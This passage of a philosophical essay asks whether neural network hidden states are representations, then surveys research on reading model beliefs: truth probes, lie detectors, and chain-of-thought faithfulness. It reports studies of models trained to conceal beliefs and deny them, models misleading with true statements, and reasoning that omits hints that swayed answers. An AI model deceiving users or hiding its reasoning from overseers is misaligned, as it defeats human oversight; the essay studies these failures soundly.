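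Comparing a trained network's result with an untrained network's rules out findings that come only from the inputs or the method. Both networks must be tested with the same type of mapping, fitted on the same amount of data. Equal scores don't show that the trained network lacks the content, because both networks may carry the same information while only the trained one uses it. A higher score for the trained network shows that training made a difference, but not which label for the content is right.

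Testing on new examples rules out mappings that have memorised old ones, such as the mapping that failed on unfamiliar names. But the new examples must differ from the old ones in the right way. If the new photographs of tanks were also taken in the morning, a detector of morning light would pass. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces. If she really compares the two relations, she should also be able to do the task with arrows pointing up and down. They cite evidence that inner variables found with linear mappings help predict how well a language model will do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies within a range when the currency changes.

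## Are hidden states representations, or only steps between input and output?

A sceptic can accept all these experimental results and still deny that hidden activations stand for anything. When someone presses a light switch, a current flows and the lamp comes on. The current carries information about the switch, and interrupting it turns the lamp off, but we can explain why the lamp comes on without saying that the current represents the switch. Like the current, hidden activations might all be causal relays, states that pass an effect along without standing for anything.

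### Numbers passed between processes

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Engineers at the time usually gave a robot one part that built a description of its surroundings and another that used it to plan. Brooks instead used many simple processes that ran in parallel, each connected to the world through its own sensing and action, and nothing in the robot held a general description of the office.

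Suppose one process in such a robot sends the number 0.4 to another. Nothing documents what 0.4 stands for, so an observer has to examine both processes. She finds that the first sends higher numbers when something is close on the left, and the second turns the robot further to the right when the number is higher. She could say 0.4 means "obstacle on the left" or "turn right", and the robot would behave the same either way. Brooks thought this was the most one could say about the numbers in his robots, and he wrote that representations "appear only in the eye or mind of the observer".

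Brooks contrasted his approach with connectionism. Connectionists also built systems from simple processors that passed numbers to one another, but they hoped distributed representations would arise in their networks. Brooks did not, because he believed representations were unnecessary.

Having to look at both processes to interpret the number is a weak reason to deny that it has content. The written word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so we also have to know something about the writer and the reader to interpret it. Brooks's better argument is that the robot behaves the same way whichever reading the observer prefers. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply in the same volume of the journal, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought there was a limit to how far a creature without concepts could go.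 The success of a few office robots can't show where that limit is, or whether trained networks are beyond it.

### A job description

William Ramsey, one of the three philosophers who trained Networks A and B, was a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, when connectionism was flourishing there. He often asked how the units inside a network functioned as representations, and people would shrug and reply, "what else could they be doing?" In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey answers that the units could be relaying causes without representing anything.

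William Ramsey calls his test the *job description challenge*. Anyone who says that a state is a representation must explain how it serves as one in the system, and its content must be relevant to what it does. A theory of content isn't enough, because it explains what a representation is about but not why the state counts as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, imagines a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. She can explain the filtering by describing the kidney's tubes and hormones, so we would want to know what the word "representation" adds.

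Ramsey finds four notions of representation in theories of the mind.

| Notion | What is supposed to represent | Example | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | What one part of a program passes to another | The running total in a program that multiplies by repeated addition | Representation |
| Structural | Part of a map or model that the system uses in place of the real thing | A groove in a toy car with the shape of the road | Representation |
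| Receptor | A state that reliably responds to something | A brain cell that responds to edges | Causal relay |
| Tacit | A system's know-how, spread over its whole structure | The weights of Network A | Disposition |

He associates the first two with classical theories, which treat the mind as a program that manipulates symbols, and the last two with connectionism and neuroscience. He accepts only the first two as representations. He concludes that if connectionist theories turn out to be right, much of our thinking involves no representations, and there may be no beliefs.

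Two toy cars illustrate the difference between a structural representation and a receptor. Both have to follow an S-shaped road without a driver. In the first, when something such as the side of the track pushes a rod inwards, the rod turns the steering wheel away from it. In the second, a rudder moves along an S-shaped groove as the car drives forward, and this turns the wheels. The groove keeps the car on the road because it has the same shape as the road. Ramsey therefore says that the groove stands in for the road, whereas the rod is only a link between a push and a turn.

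The groove can also be wrong in a way that the rod can't. If the road bends the other way, the car with the groove follows the groove off the road, while the car with the rod still turns away from the sides.

Almost anything reliably responds to something, so receptors are everywhere. The philosopher Fred Dretske therefore added a condition that a state represents something only if it acquired its job in the system because it responds to that thing. Ramsey thinks this still includes too much. *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (Sprevak, 2011) describes his example of the firing pin in a gun. The pin reliably responds to the trigger, and the maker put it there for that reason, but we wouldn't say that it represents the trigger. In another of Ramsey's examples, someone plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. The gardener relies on the way the shadow depends on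 the sun, but only to keep cool. Someone who used the same shadow as a sundial would be using it as a representation.

This objection matters for trained networks because many hidden units roughly meet Dretske's condition. Backpropagation strengthens a unit's connections because its responses help to reduce the loss. If the firing pin also meets the condition, we need some other reason to say that the units represent anything.

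Ramsey has a similar objection to tacit representation. Network A's weights dispose it to answer "true" to "Dogs have fur", but a wine glass also has a structure that disposes it to break, and that structure doesn't represent breaking. Morgan replies that an ordinary computer may also scatter a symbol across its memory. But the computer's processor can read that symbol without reading the others. Nobody has found anything in Network A that reads "Dogs have fur" separately from the rest of the information stored in its weights.

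### How a subtask gives content to hidden states

A program that multiplies 4 by 3 might start from 0 and call an addition subroutine three times, so the running total is 4, then 8, then 12. The user enters 4 and 3 and sees 12, but never sees the 8. This hidden state still has content because the subroutine is adding only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. The display of Cummins's adding machine has content for the same reason.

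The general argument has four steps:

1. The task that a program performs gives content to its inputs and outputs.
2. The program does this task by dividing it into smaller ones, and a different part of the program does each of them.
3. A part does its subtask only if its own inputs and outputs stand for whatever the subtask is about.
4. These inputs and outputs are internal states of the program, so some of its internal states have content.

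The second step may fail for a neural network such as Network A, in which no part has an obvious job of its own. If the parts have no subtasks, the argument shows only that the inputs and outputs of the whole network have content. That would explain why we can read the inputs and outputs easily but the hidden activations only poorly. We know the task of the whole network because we chose it, but we don't know of any tasks for its parts.

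Morgan objects to the third step. He says the purpose of dividing a task is to reach parts so simple that they no longer deal with the subject of the whole. In a chess program, for example, a subroutine that picks the larger of two numbers has nothing to do with bishops. This is a good reason not to attribute the content of the whole task to every part. But the numbers the subroutine compares still stand for something. If another part produced them by evaluating positions, they stand for the values of those positions.

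The argument may also look circular. We call the subroutine an adder because its inputs stand for numbers, and we say they stand for numbers because it is an adder. Cummins's condition helps, because most interpretations of most devices would fail it.

Knowing what the whole system's inputs and outputs stand for also helps us interpret the states between them. Suppose a bell rings if the front and back doors are both open or if a window is open. The sensors give a high voltage for "open". One gate combines the signals from the two doors and sends the result along a wire to a second gate, which combines it with the window's signal. A high voltage on this wire means that both doors are open, whether we take high or low to mean "true" there. If high means "true", the first gate is AND. If low means "true", the first gate is NAND, which gives "true" unless both inputs are true. A high voltage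 then means that "at least one door is closed" is false, so both doors are open.

The argument doesn't require a programmer to have written the parts. If parts of a trained network compute identifiable subtasks, the hidden activations that pass between them are representations by Ramsey's standard. Some networks seem to have such parts. In the network for modular addition, the middle stage computes the cosine of a sum only if its inputs stand for the sines and cosines of the two angles. In the weight-sparse model that closes strings, the part that selects the closing mark similarly relies on the unit that distinguishes double from single quotation marks.

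In these cases Ramsey should accept that the hidden activations have content. But this conclusion doesn't extend to every activation in a large model, because researchers have found subtasks mainly in small networks and in selected prompts. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) also warns against taking the division into subtasks too far. One group of neurons in a brain may contribute to many functions, and one function may involve many groups. If the same is true of a language model, a hidden unit may have a function in one task and none that we can identify in another.

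### Maps inside networks

Another reply to Ramsey is that connectionist networks contain structural representations too. In *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009) start with a network that learned to tell mines from rocks. After training, the network has one region of activation space for mines and another for rocks. They say the distances between its hidden patterns reflect the similarities between real mines and rocks.

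Their better example takes up one of Ramsey's own cases. He imagines someone who writes down her relatives' names and connects them with labelled arrows. She can then work out relationships that nobody told her about. If one arrow shows that Bob is Jim's father and another shows that Jim is Mary's father, then Bob is Mary's grandfather. Ramsey accepts this diagram as a structural representation. By 1986, Geoffrey Hinton had already trained a network on facts about family trees, and it could infer relationships missing from its training set.

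Ramsey was not convinced by evidence from clusters of hidden activation patterns. He argued that clusters reveal how a network represents things only if we already assume that its hidden units represent something, and "the mere clustering in the response profile doesn't show this". Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez answer that he should look at the relations among hidden states rather than at single states. Like a single hidden state, a single name on the family diagram doesn't model anything by itself.

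They are right about the diagram, but Ramsey still has a point. The person with the diagram follows its arrows to reach her answer, and the car steers by the groove, but a network might have hidden patterns in a meaningful arrangement without using the arrangement. Braun and colleagues arranged hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Hinton's network is stronger evidence than the one for mines and rocks because it gave correct answers it hadn't been trained to give, and a plausible explanation is that it used the structure of the family. To confirm this, someone would have to change a person's position in the hidden arrangement and check that the answers about that person's relatives changed to match.

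Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez also argue that maps and subtasks involve representation only with reference to a cognitive agent. If so, classical programs fail the job description challenge too. Ramsey would reply with the example of the car, which has no driver to interpret the groove.

Sprevak thinks Ramsey fails to separate the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of how it gets its particular content. A map may be useful because it resembles a place, but that doesn't show that the resemblance makes it about the place. The letters of Sprevak's car registration have the same structure as those of his dog's name, but neither represents the other. A crude map of the United Kingdom can be about the United Kingdom even though the shapes don't match. A state could therefore get its content by responding to something and still serve as part of a model. For example,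 when a cell in the visual system responds to an edge, the rest of the system may use the cell's activity as a stand-in for the edge to locate an object.

The most useful reply is that whether a hidden state is a representation depends on how later layers use it, because we can look for that use. A hidden unit that responds to edges may only pass a signal along in one network but be part of a model of an object in another. If later layers combine its activation with other states to infer something about an object, we have a reason to say that the unit represents edges. We have no such reason with a firing pin, which only sets off the next event.

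Grush (2008), in *Representation Reconsidered*, a review of Ramsey's book with the same title, adds that the kinds of representation don't match the kinds of theory as neatly as Ramsey supposes. In some theories, the brain contains emulators, circuits that simulate how the body will respond to a command. An emulator is a model in Ramsey's sense, although these theories come from control engineering and are very different from classical ones. Ramsey regards them as exceptions, but Morgan says that similar models are central to neuroscience.

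Grush also suspects that the brain uses representations for some tasks but not others. The same could be true of a neural network, in which case there would be no single answer to whether its hidden states are representations.

### Fuel gauges, oil lights and cavefish

Morgan argues that receptors and maps do not differ in kind. He takes his account of structural representation from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who sets three conditions: relations among internal states must match relations among external things, changes in the external things must cause the changes in the internal states, and the internal states must guide behaviour towards what they represent.

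The neurons that help fruit flies avoid heat meet all three of Gallistel's conditions. They respond to temperature, their activity varies in proportion to it, and the fly uses them to find cooler places. Dretske would count them as representations too, because they acquired their role by responding to temperature in a way that helps the fly. Gallistel adds only the condition that relations match, and Morgan points out that anything that reliably varies with something else has at least a simple match of this kind. An oil warning light is a measuring instrument just as a fuel gauge is, even though the light has only two states and the gauge has many.

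Biological clocks are another example. Most organisms have an internal cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in time with the sun. Gallistel and Dretske would both count this cycle as a representation. The Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years, has a 47-hour cycle. That cycle no longer responds to day and night or guides behaviour in relation to them, so neither account counts it as one.

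Morgan makes a strong case that Gallistel and Dretske count the same things as representations. It is less clear that he has removed Ramsey's distinction, because the groove in the toy car doesn't seem to meet Gallistel's second condition. If someone rebuilds the road, the groove stays as it was. The person who cut the groove may have copied the road, but that causal link is in the past, whereas the rod responds to the track as the car drives along it. A trained network's weights, like the groove, reflect what the network met in training, and its hidden activations, like the rod, respond to the present input.

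Even if Morgan is right, we still have to decide whether receptors and maps are both representations or both something less. He thinks they may be representations, but that this doesn't make them mental, because plants have internal clocks too. Minds seem special because we can think about things that aren't affecting us at the time. The philosopher Andy Clark gives the example of counting the windows of your New York apartment while on holiday in Rome. The hidden activations linked to a rabbit before Claude wrote its rhyme are at least a candidate for this in a language model, since no rabbit had yet appeared in the couplet.

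### Does a capable network have to represent the world?

In *The Physics of Representation* (2021), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack claims that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must contain representations that reflect the world's structure, and he cites the success of deep networks as support. Without such representations, he says, the system would have to learn an arbitrary function from inputs to outputs, and there are far too many possible inputs for that.

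There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels in which each pixel is black or white. If the right label for each image had nothing to do with the labels for others, no training set would be large enough. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits because nearby pixels are usually related and because a 7 is still a 7 when someone writes it slightly further to the left.

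Poldrack's argument is a good one for thinking that a successful network must suit the world in some way, but a network can do so without any state that is about the world. Engineers often design image networks to apply the same small set of weights at every position. This suits a world in which objects can appear anywhere, but no hidden activation stands for that fact. A bird's wing suits the air in a similar way. Ramsey would call this kind of fit tacit representation and say that it is a disposition. The argument therefore doesn't show that any particular hidden activation has content, and "must" is too strong a word for what it does show.

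### Three uses of one word

People who argue about whether hidden states are representations often mean different things by "representation". Baker and colleagues, who are philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, compare how their fields use the word and distinguish three levels.

At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. Computer scientists commonly use the word in this sense when they call a hidden layer a representation of the input.

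At the second level, the information must also be relevant to a goal or in a form that a later process could easily use. The retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to do a lot of processing before a simple decoder can extract it. A linear probe tests for representations at this second level.

The third level requires the system to use the state. Researchers usually test this by changing the state and observing the effect. For example, changing the activity of cells that respond to motion can change a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving.

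At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which level they relied on in their publications. Some thought at a higher level than they published, but none did the reverse. This informal poll suggests that a researcher may believe a network uses a state while claiming in print only that someone could decode it.

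Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research questions, and they think that what "really" is a representation matters much less once we separate them. This doesn't adequately answer Ramsey. A firing pin carries information about the trigger in a form that affects the next part of the gun, and the gun uses that information. We can exclude the firing pin from the third level only by saying that a gun has no goals of its own, and a network that sorts photographs doesn't obviously have any either.

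Even when we know how a system uses a state, we may not know what the state represents. Certain cells in a frog respond to small dark moving spots and cause the frog to strike. Researchers agree about what the cells do but still dispute whether the cells represent food or small moving objects.

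## What can be said about a network whose hidden activations cannot be read?

Egan thinks we don't have to choose one answer in the dispute over what the frog's cells represent. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment can say that they represent flies, someone explaining how the frog stays alive can say food, and someone studying the mechanism can say small dark moving things. She gives this answer to a reader of her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book. If she is right, there may be no content for us to discover in an unreadable network, and what we lack is a good description of what the network computes.

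### The function and the gloss

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. One is mathematical content, which a mechanism has when it computes a mathematical function. Its inputs represent the function's arguments and its outputs represent the values. One of her examples is a filter from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision that calculates how light intensity changes across an image. A simplified version works along a single row of points. For each point, it adds the intensities of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the intensity of the point itself. If the row is 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the results for the four inner points are 0, 6, −6 and 0, with the sign changing where the intensity jumps from 2 to 8.

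The filter would compute the same function in an ear as in an eye. When a vision scientist says that the change of sign represents the edge of an object, she adds what Egan calls cognitive content, to connect the calculation with the ability she wants to explain, which is seeing where things are. Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states track edges on Earth, and an exact copy whose states track shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. A textbook for both planets would need a new word, "edgedow", which would help readers on Earth less than "edge". Because the mechanism is the same on both planets, Egan treats "edge", "shadow" and "edgedow" as glosses for different audiences.

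Whether a response counts as a mistake also depends on the task. In poor light, the mechanism may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It still computes its usual function correctly. We say that it misrepresents the shadow only because we wanted to explain how the animal sees objects, and this time the computation didn't help the animal see them.

Egan's mathematical content requires a function that we already understand from elsewhere, so writing down the weighted sums and ReLUs in a layer isn't enough to make a network readable. In one theory of movement, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If a cup is at (40, 60) and the hand is at (10, 20), the difference is (30, 40). A sailor can use the same subtraction to find her course to a buried treasure if she knows where her ship and the treasure lie relative to her home port. Sines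 and cosines gave us this kind of understanding of the modular-addition network. For most of a language model, we have only a formula with billions of weights, which lets a computer reproduce the outputs but doesn't help anyone understand them.

In 2014, Egan held that a state's mathematical content is essential to it. In her recent summary, she says that no content is essential to a state, that every attribution of content serves a purpose, and that there is little point in asking whether neurons really represent vectors. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's view as an alternative to both realism about content and fictionalism, which treats content as a useful fiction.

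A reader of the summary objected that Egan can't separate the theory from the gloss, because even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets it. Egan replied that we do describe the ability we want to explain in such terms, but the explanation needn't use them. This reply works for the frog, because anyone can see what the frog does. It helps less with a hidden layer, because we know what the whole network can do but usually not what the layer contributes, so there is no ability for a gloss to refer to.

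Egan combines pragmatism about content with realism about vehicles, two views that Mace and Roskies call "uneasy bedfellows" in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. Sparse autoencoders suggest one reason the two views may conflict. Dictionaries of different sizes divide the same layer into different directions, and researchers may prefer one division because its labels make more sense. If content helps determine what counts as a vehicle, then vehicles, like content, depend on our purposes.

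### Judging the whole system

We can also attribute content to the system as a whole, without reading its hidden activations. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when they expect a computer to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that a system we can reliably predict this way has beliefs, and that we don't have to find a separate inner state for each one.

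Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, pay more attention to a system's history. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low for the loan. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her credit. She can't find out from a diagram of the network's 150,000 or so connections. Its training is more informative, because the designers compared its outputs with the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliations.

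Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should give an externalist explanation of the content of AI systems, based on how the systems relate to their environment and to the people who train and use them. They think existing externalist theories need changes, because philosophers built them around humans.

Lucie then points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its first output, 13,483, means about her. The bank answers that it doesn't mean anything by itself. It's hard to find a better answer in the network's training history, because nobody ever compared that number with anything. Lucie can also know why 550 is about credit without knowing why she got 550 instead of 700.

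When we judge a system by its behaviour, we rely on only the part we have seen. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) adapts a comparison from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which gardeners trim different bushes into the same elephant shape, although the branches inside differ. Such internal differences between networks can lead to different outputs on new inputs. For example, a network for |*x*| and one for the triangle wave that repeats the values of |*x*| from −1 to 1 agree on that interval, but for the input 1.5, the first gives 1.5 and the second 0.5.

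A defender of Dennett can reply that his stance concerns what a system would do as well as what it has done. The two networks would respond differently to 1.5, so it was always wrong to interpret them the same way, and one more test would have shown this. We also attribute beliefs to other people on incomplete evidence. This reply is a good defence of the stance as an account of what beliefs are, but it is little help to someone who has to rely on a model before anyone has thought of the right test. Looking inside a model can help people find that test, as it did for the model that counted brackets.

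Goldstein and Levinstein argue against the related claim that memorised text and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. Even if they are right about language models in general, a shortcut may still explain a particular answer.

### A log of beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person's brain, but engineers can record nearly everything that happens in a neural network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore proposes "thought logging", a program that would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes as they change. His short example for a chess system lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen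 to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

The log would need more than a list of active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log would also have to distinguish goals from beliefs, since a system that expects an earthquake is different from one that wants to cause one. A complete log is probably impossible, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important.

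He wants to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, so he allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

Some current methods recover whole propositions, but only of kinds that researchers choose beforehand. One team trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers changed the activations so that a black piece on one square became white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers also describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues for texts about where people live. One probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third matches the names to the countries. Together they can produce a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy".

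Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they mostly find concepts and don't show how the concepts combine. Their labels can also mislead, because a feature labeled "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters someone, and a model, like a person, can flatter without representing flattery. Chalmers finds no established way to read goals or degrees of confidence from activations, and he expects the project to take decades.

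### Looking for truth in the activations

To log a model's beliefs, we would at least have to know which statements it treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods for this on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. For the first, they trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes did well until they inserted a negation, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

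| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The training data for the last column included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did little better than chance.

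Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true from false statements generally, and another that separates them the opposite way when a statement contains a negation. Suppose a true statement without a negation scores 1 on the general direction and 1.5 on the other, but a true negated statement scores 1 and −1.5. A probe trained only on statements without negations may add the two scores, giving 2.5 for the first statement and −0.5 for the second, and so classify the second as false. By separating the two directions, Bürger and colleagues classified statements as true or false with about 94 per cent accuracy.

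The second method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, Contrast-Consistent Search, needs no labels. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to reduce

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the plain and the negated statement. The first term is small if they add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives the pair 0.01 and 0.99 has a loss of only 0.0001. Unfortunately, so does a probe that gives every plain statement 0.99 and every negated one 0.01, whether or not they are true.

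In two of the three layers, the probes essentially learned to tell plain statements from negated ones. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, although the method's originally reported accuracy on other data was often above 80 per cent. Requiring the probes to follow more rules of probability wouldn't solve the problem, because properties other than truth can satisfy those rules too. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

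A probe can be accurate without revealing a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can predict prices accurately by reversing his advice, but her predictions aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Likewise, a probe may extract information that the model uses differently or not at all.

More recent work tries to detect lies, which requires knowing what the model represents as true as well as what it outputs. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe detected at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a problem in how the released code set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

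Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also trained 13 models to conceal something. One kind of model treats the user as a woman. When someone asks it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "contente". When someone asks whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it. This written reasoning was the researchers' main evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Without such evidence, a model trained to say the sky is green might believe it.

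Cooney and colleagues compared these models with models that lied because a prompt told them to. Each score below is the average of the share of lies that a detector caught and the share of honest answers that it accepted as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
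| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Given a trained lie and an honest answer picked at random, each of the two probes still gave the lie the higher score about three times in four. But the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary text, no longer separated lies from honest answers. Cooney and colleagues conclude that present detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

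A model can also deceive without lying. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) showed that some models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements, because they contain no falsehood.

### Reading the written reasoning

A language model that read the 13 models' written reasoning scored 0.82, better than any detector in the table. The comparison is partly unfair, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Still, the result raises the question of why we need to read activations if a model writes down its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers.

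A model's chain of thought is output that the surrounding program feeds back to it as input, so it has public content like any other text. The activations that produced it need not have that content, and they can carry far more information. A token from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 4,096 activations stored with 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. A reader of the text learns only what the words ordinarily mean, although anyone with the weights can recompute the activations from the text.

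In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led the model to switch to that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

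*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports much higher rates for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, and counts mentions of the hint in the reasoning and in the final answer separately.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
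| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33 per cent, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. However, these figures come from a keyword search, and a model's output can mention a professor without stating that the professor's opinion affected the answer.

Measured rates of faithfulness depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated 69.7 per cent of the chains as faithful, while a system that combined text patterns with another model rated 82.6 per cent as faithful. The two methods disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with the user's opinion. The higher rates of 2026 may therefore reflect different models, hints and scoring more than any improvement since 2025.

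The steps in a chain of thought can help cause a model's answer even if they leave out why the model took them. For example, a hint in the prompt may take effect through a chain that never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that reached a hinted answer by reading "electrical path" as a physical path that must be unobstructed. The chain doesn't mention the hint, but it does contain the bad step that leads to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for such steps by having a model continue its reasoning many times from different points and checking where the hinted answer becomes more likely.

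### One medical answer

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, can take ibuprofen. The model answers no, which is correct because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

From the answer alone, we can say that the model made a true statement about two drugs. If it also correctly answers all of 200 similar questions chosen at random, we can be 95 per cent confident that it gets fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such questions wrong. If its answer changes to yes when we replace warfarin with a drug that doesn't interact with ibuprofen, it isn't just answering no to every safety question. We can then say, in Dennett's sense, that it knows about the interaction, and predict that it will also warn against naproxen, a similar painkiller.

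A network's behaviour doesn't justify the claim that any hidden state represents bleeding. A chain of thought that mentions bleeding is also behaviour, so it doesn't justify the claim either. We can delete the sentence about bleeding and let the model continue. If the answer changes, we can claim that the sentence affected it, but we still don't know what the activations that produced the sentence represent.

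Suppose we train a probe to predict from a layer's hidden activations whether two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. We test it on new pairs, including harmless ones with warfarin and dangerous ones without it. If it gets 95 per cent right, and a probe that receives only the drugs' names does much worse, we can claim that the layer carries information about the risk in an easily extracted form. This result would not show that the model uses the information or believes the combination is dangerous. Likewise, a probability of 0.9 from the probe is the probe's estimate, not the model's confidence.

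Finally, in the activation pattern for the warfarin question, we replace the component along the probe's direction with the same component from a question about a harmless pair of drugs. If the model's answer is now that ibuprofen is safe, but its answers about doses and other side effects don't change, we may claim that the model uses this component to answer the question. The usual checks for random directions and abnormal activations still apply.

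The case for content is stronger if the component also explains mistakes. For example, the model might wrongly approve ibuprofen for a patient on a less familiar anticoagulant while the component's value is too low, then correct its answer when we raise that value. We could then say that the state misrepresented the risk. Egan would still call "risk of bleeding" a gloss, but we would have used that gloss to predict the error and how to correct it.

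These experiments concern one kind of question, but a doctor who says that the model believes ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will also expect it to notice the combination when it summarises a patient's notes or drafts a prescription. As with the Spanish passage, the model might not use the same state for those tasks, so each task needs its own test.
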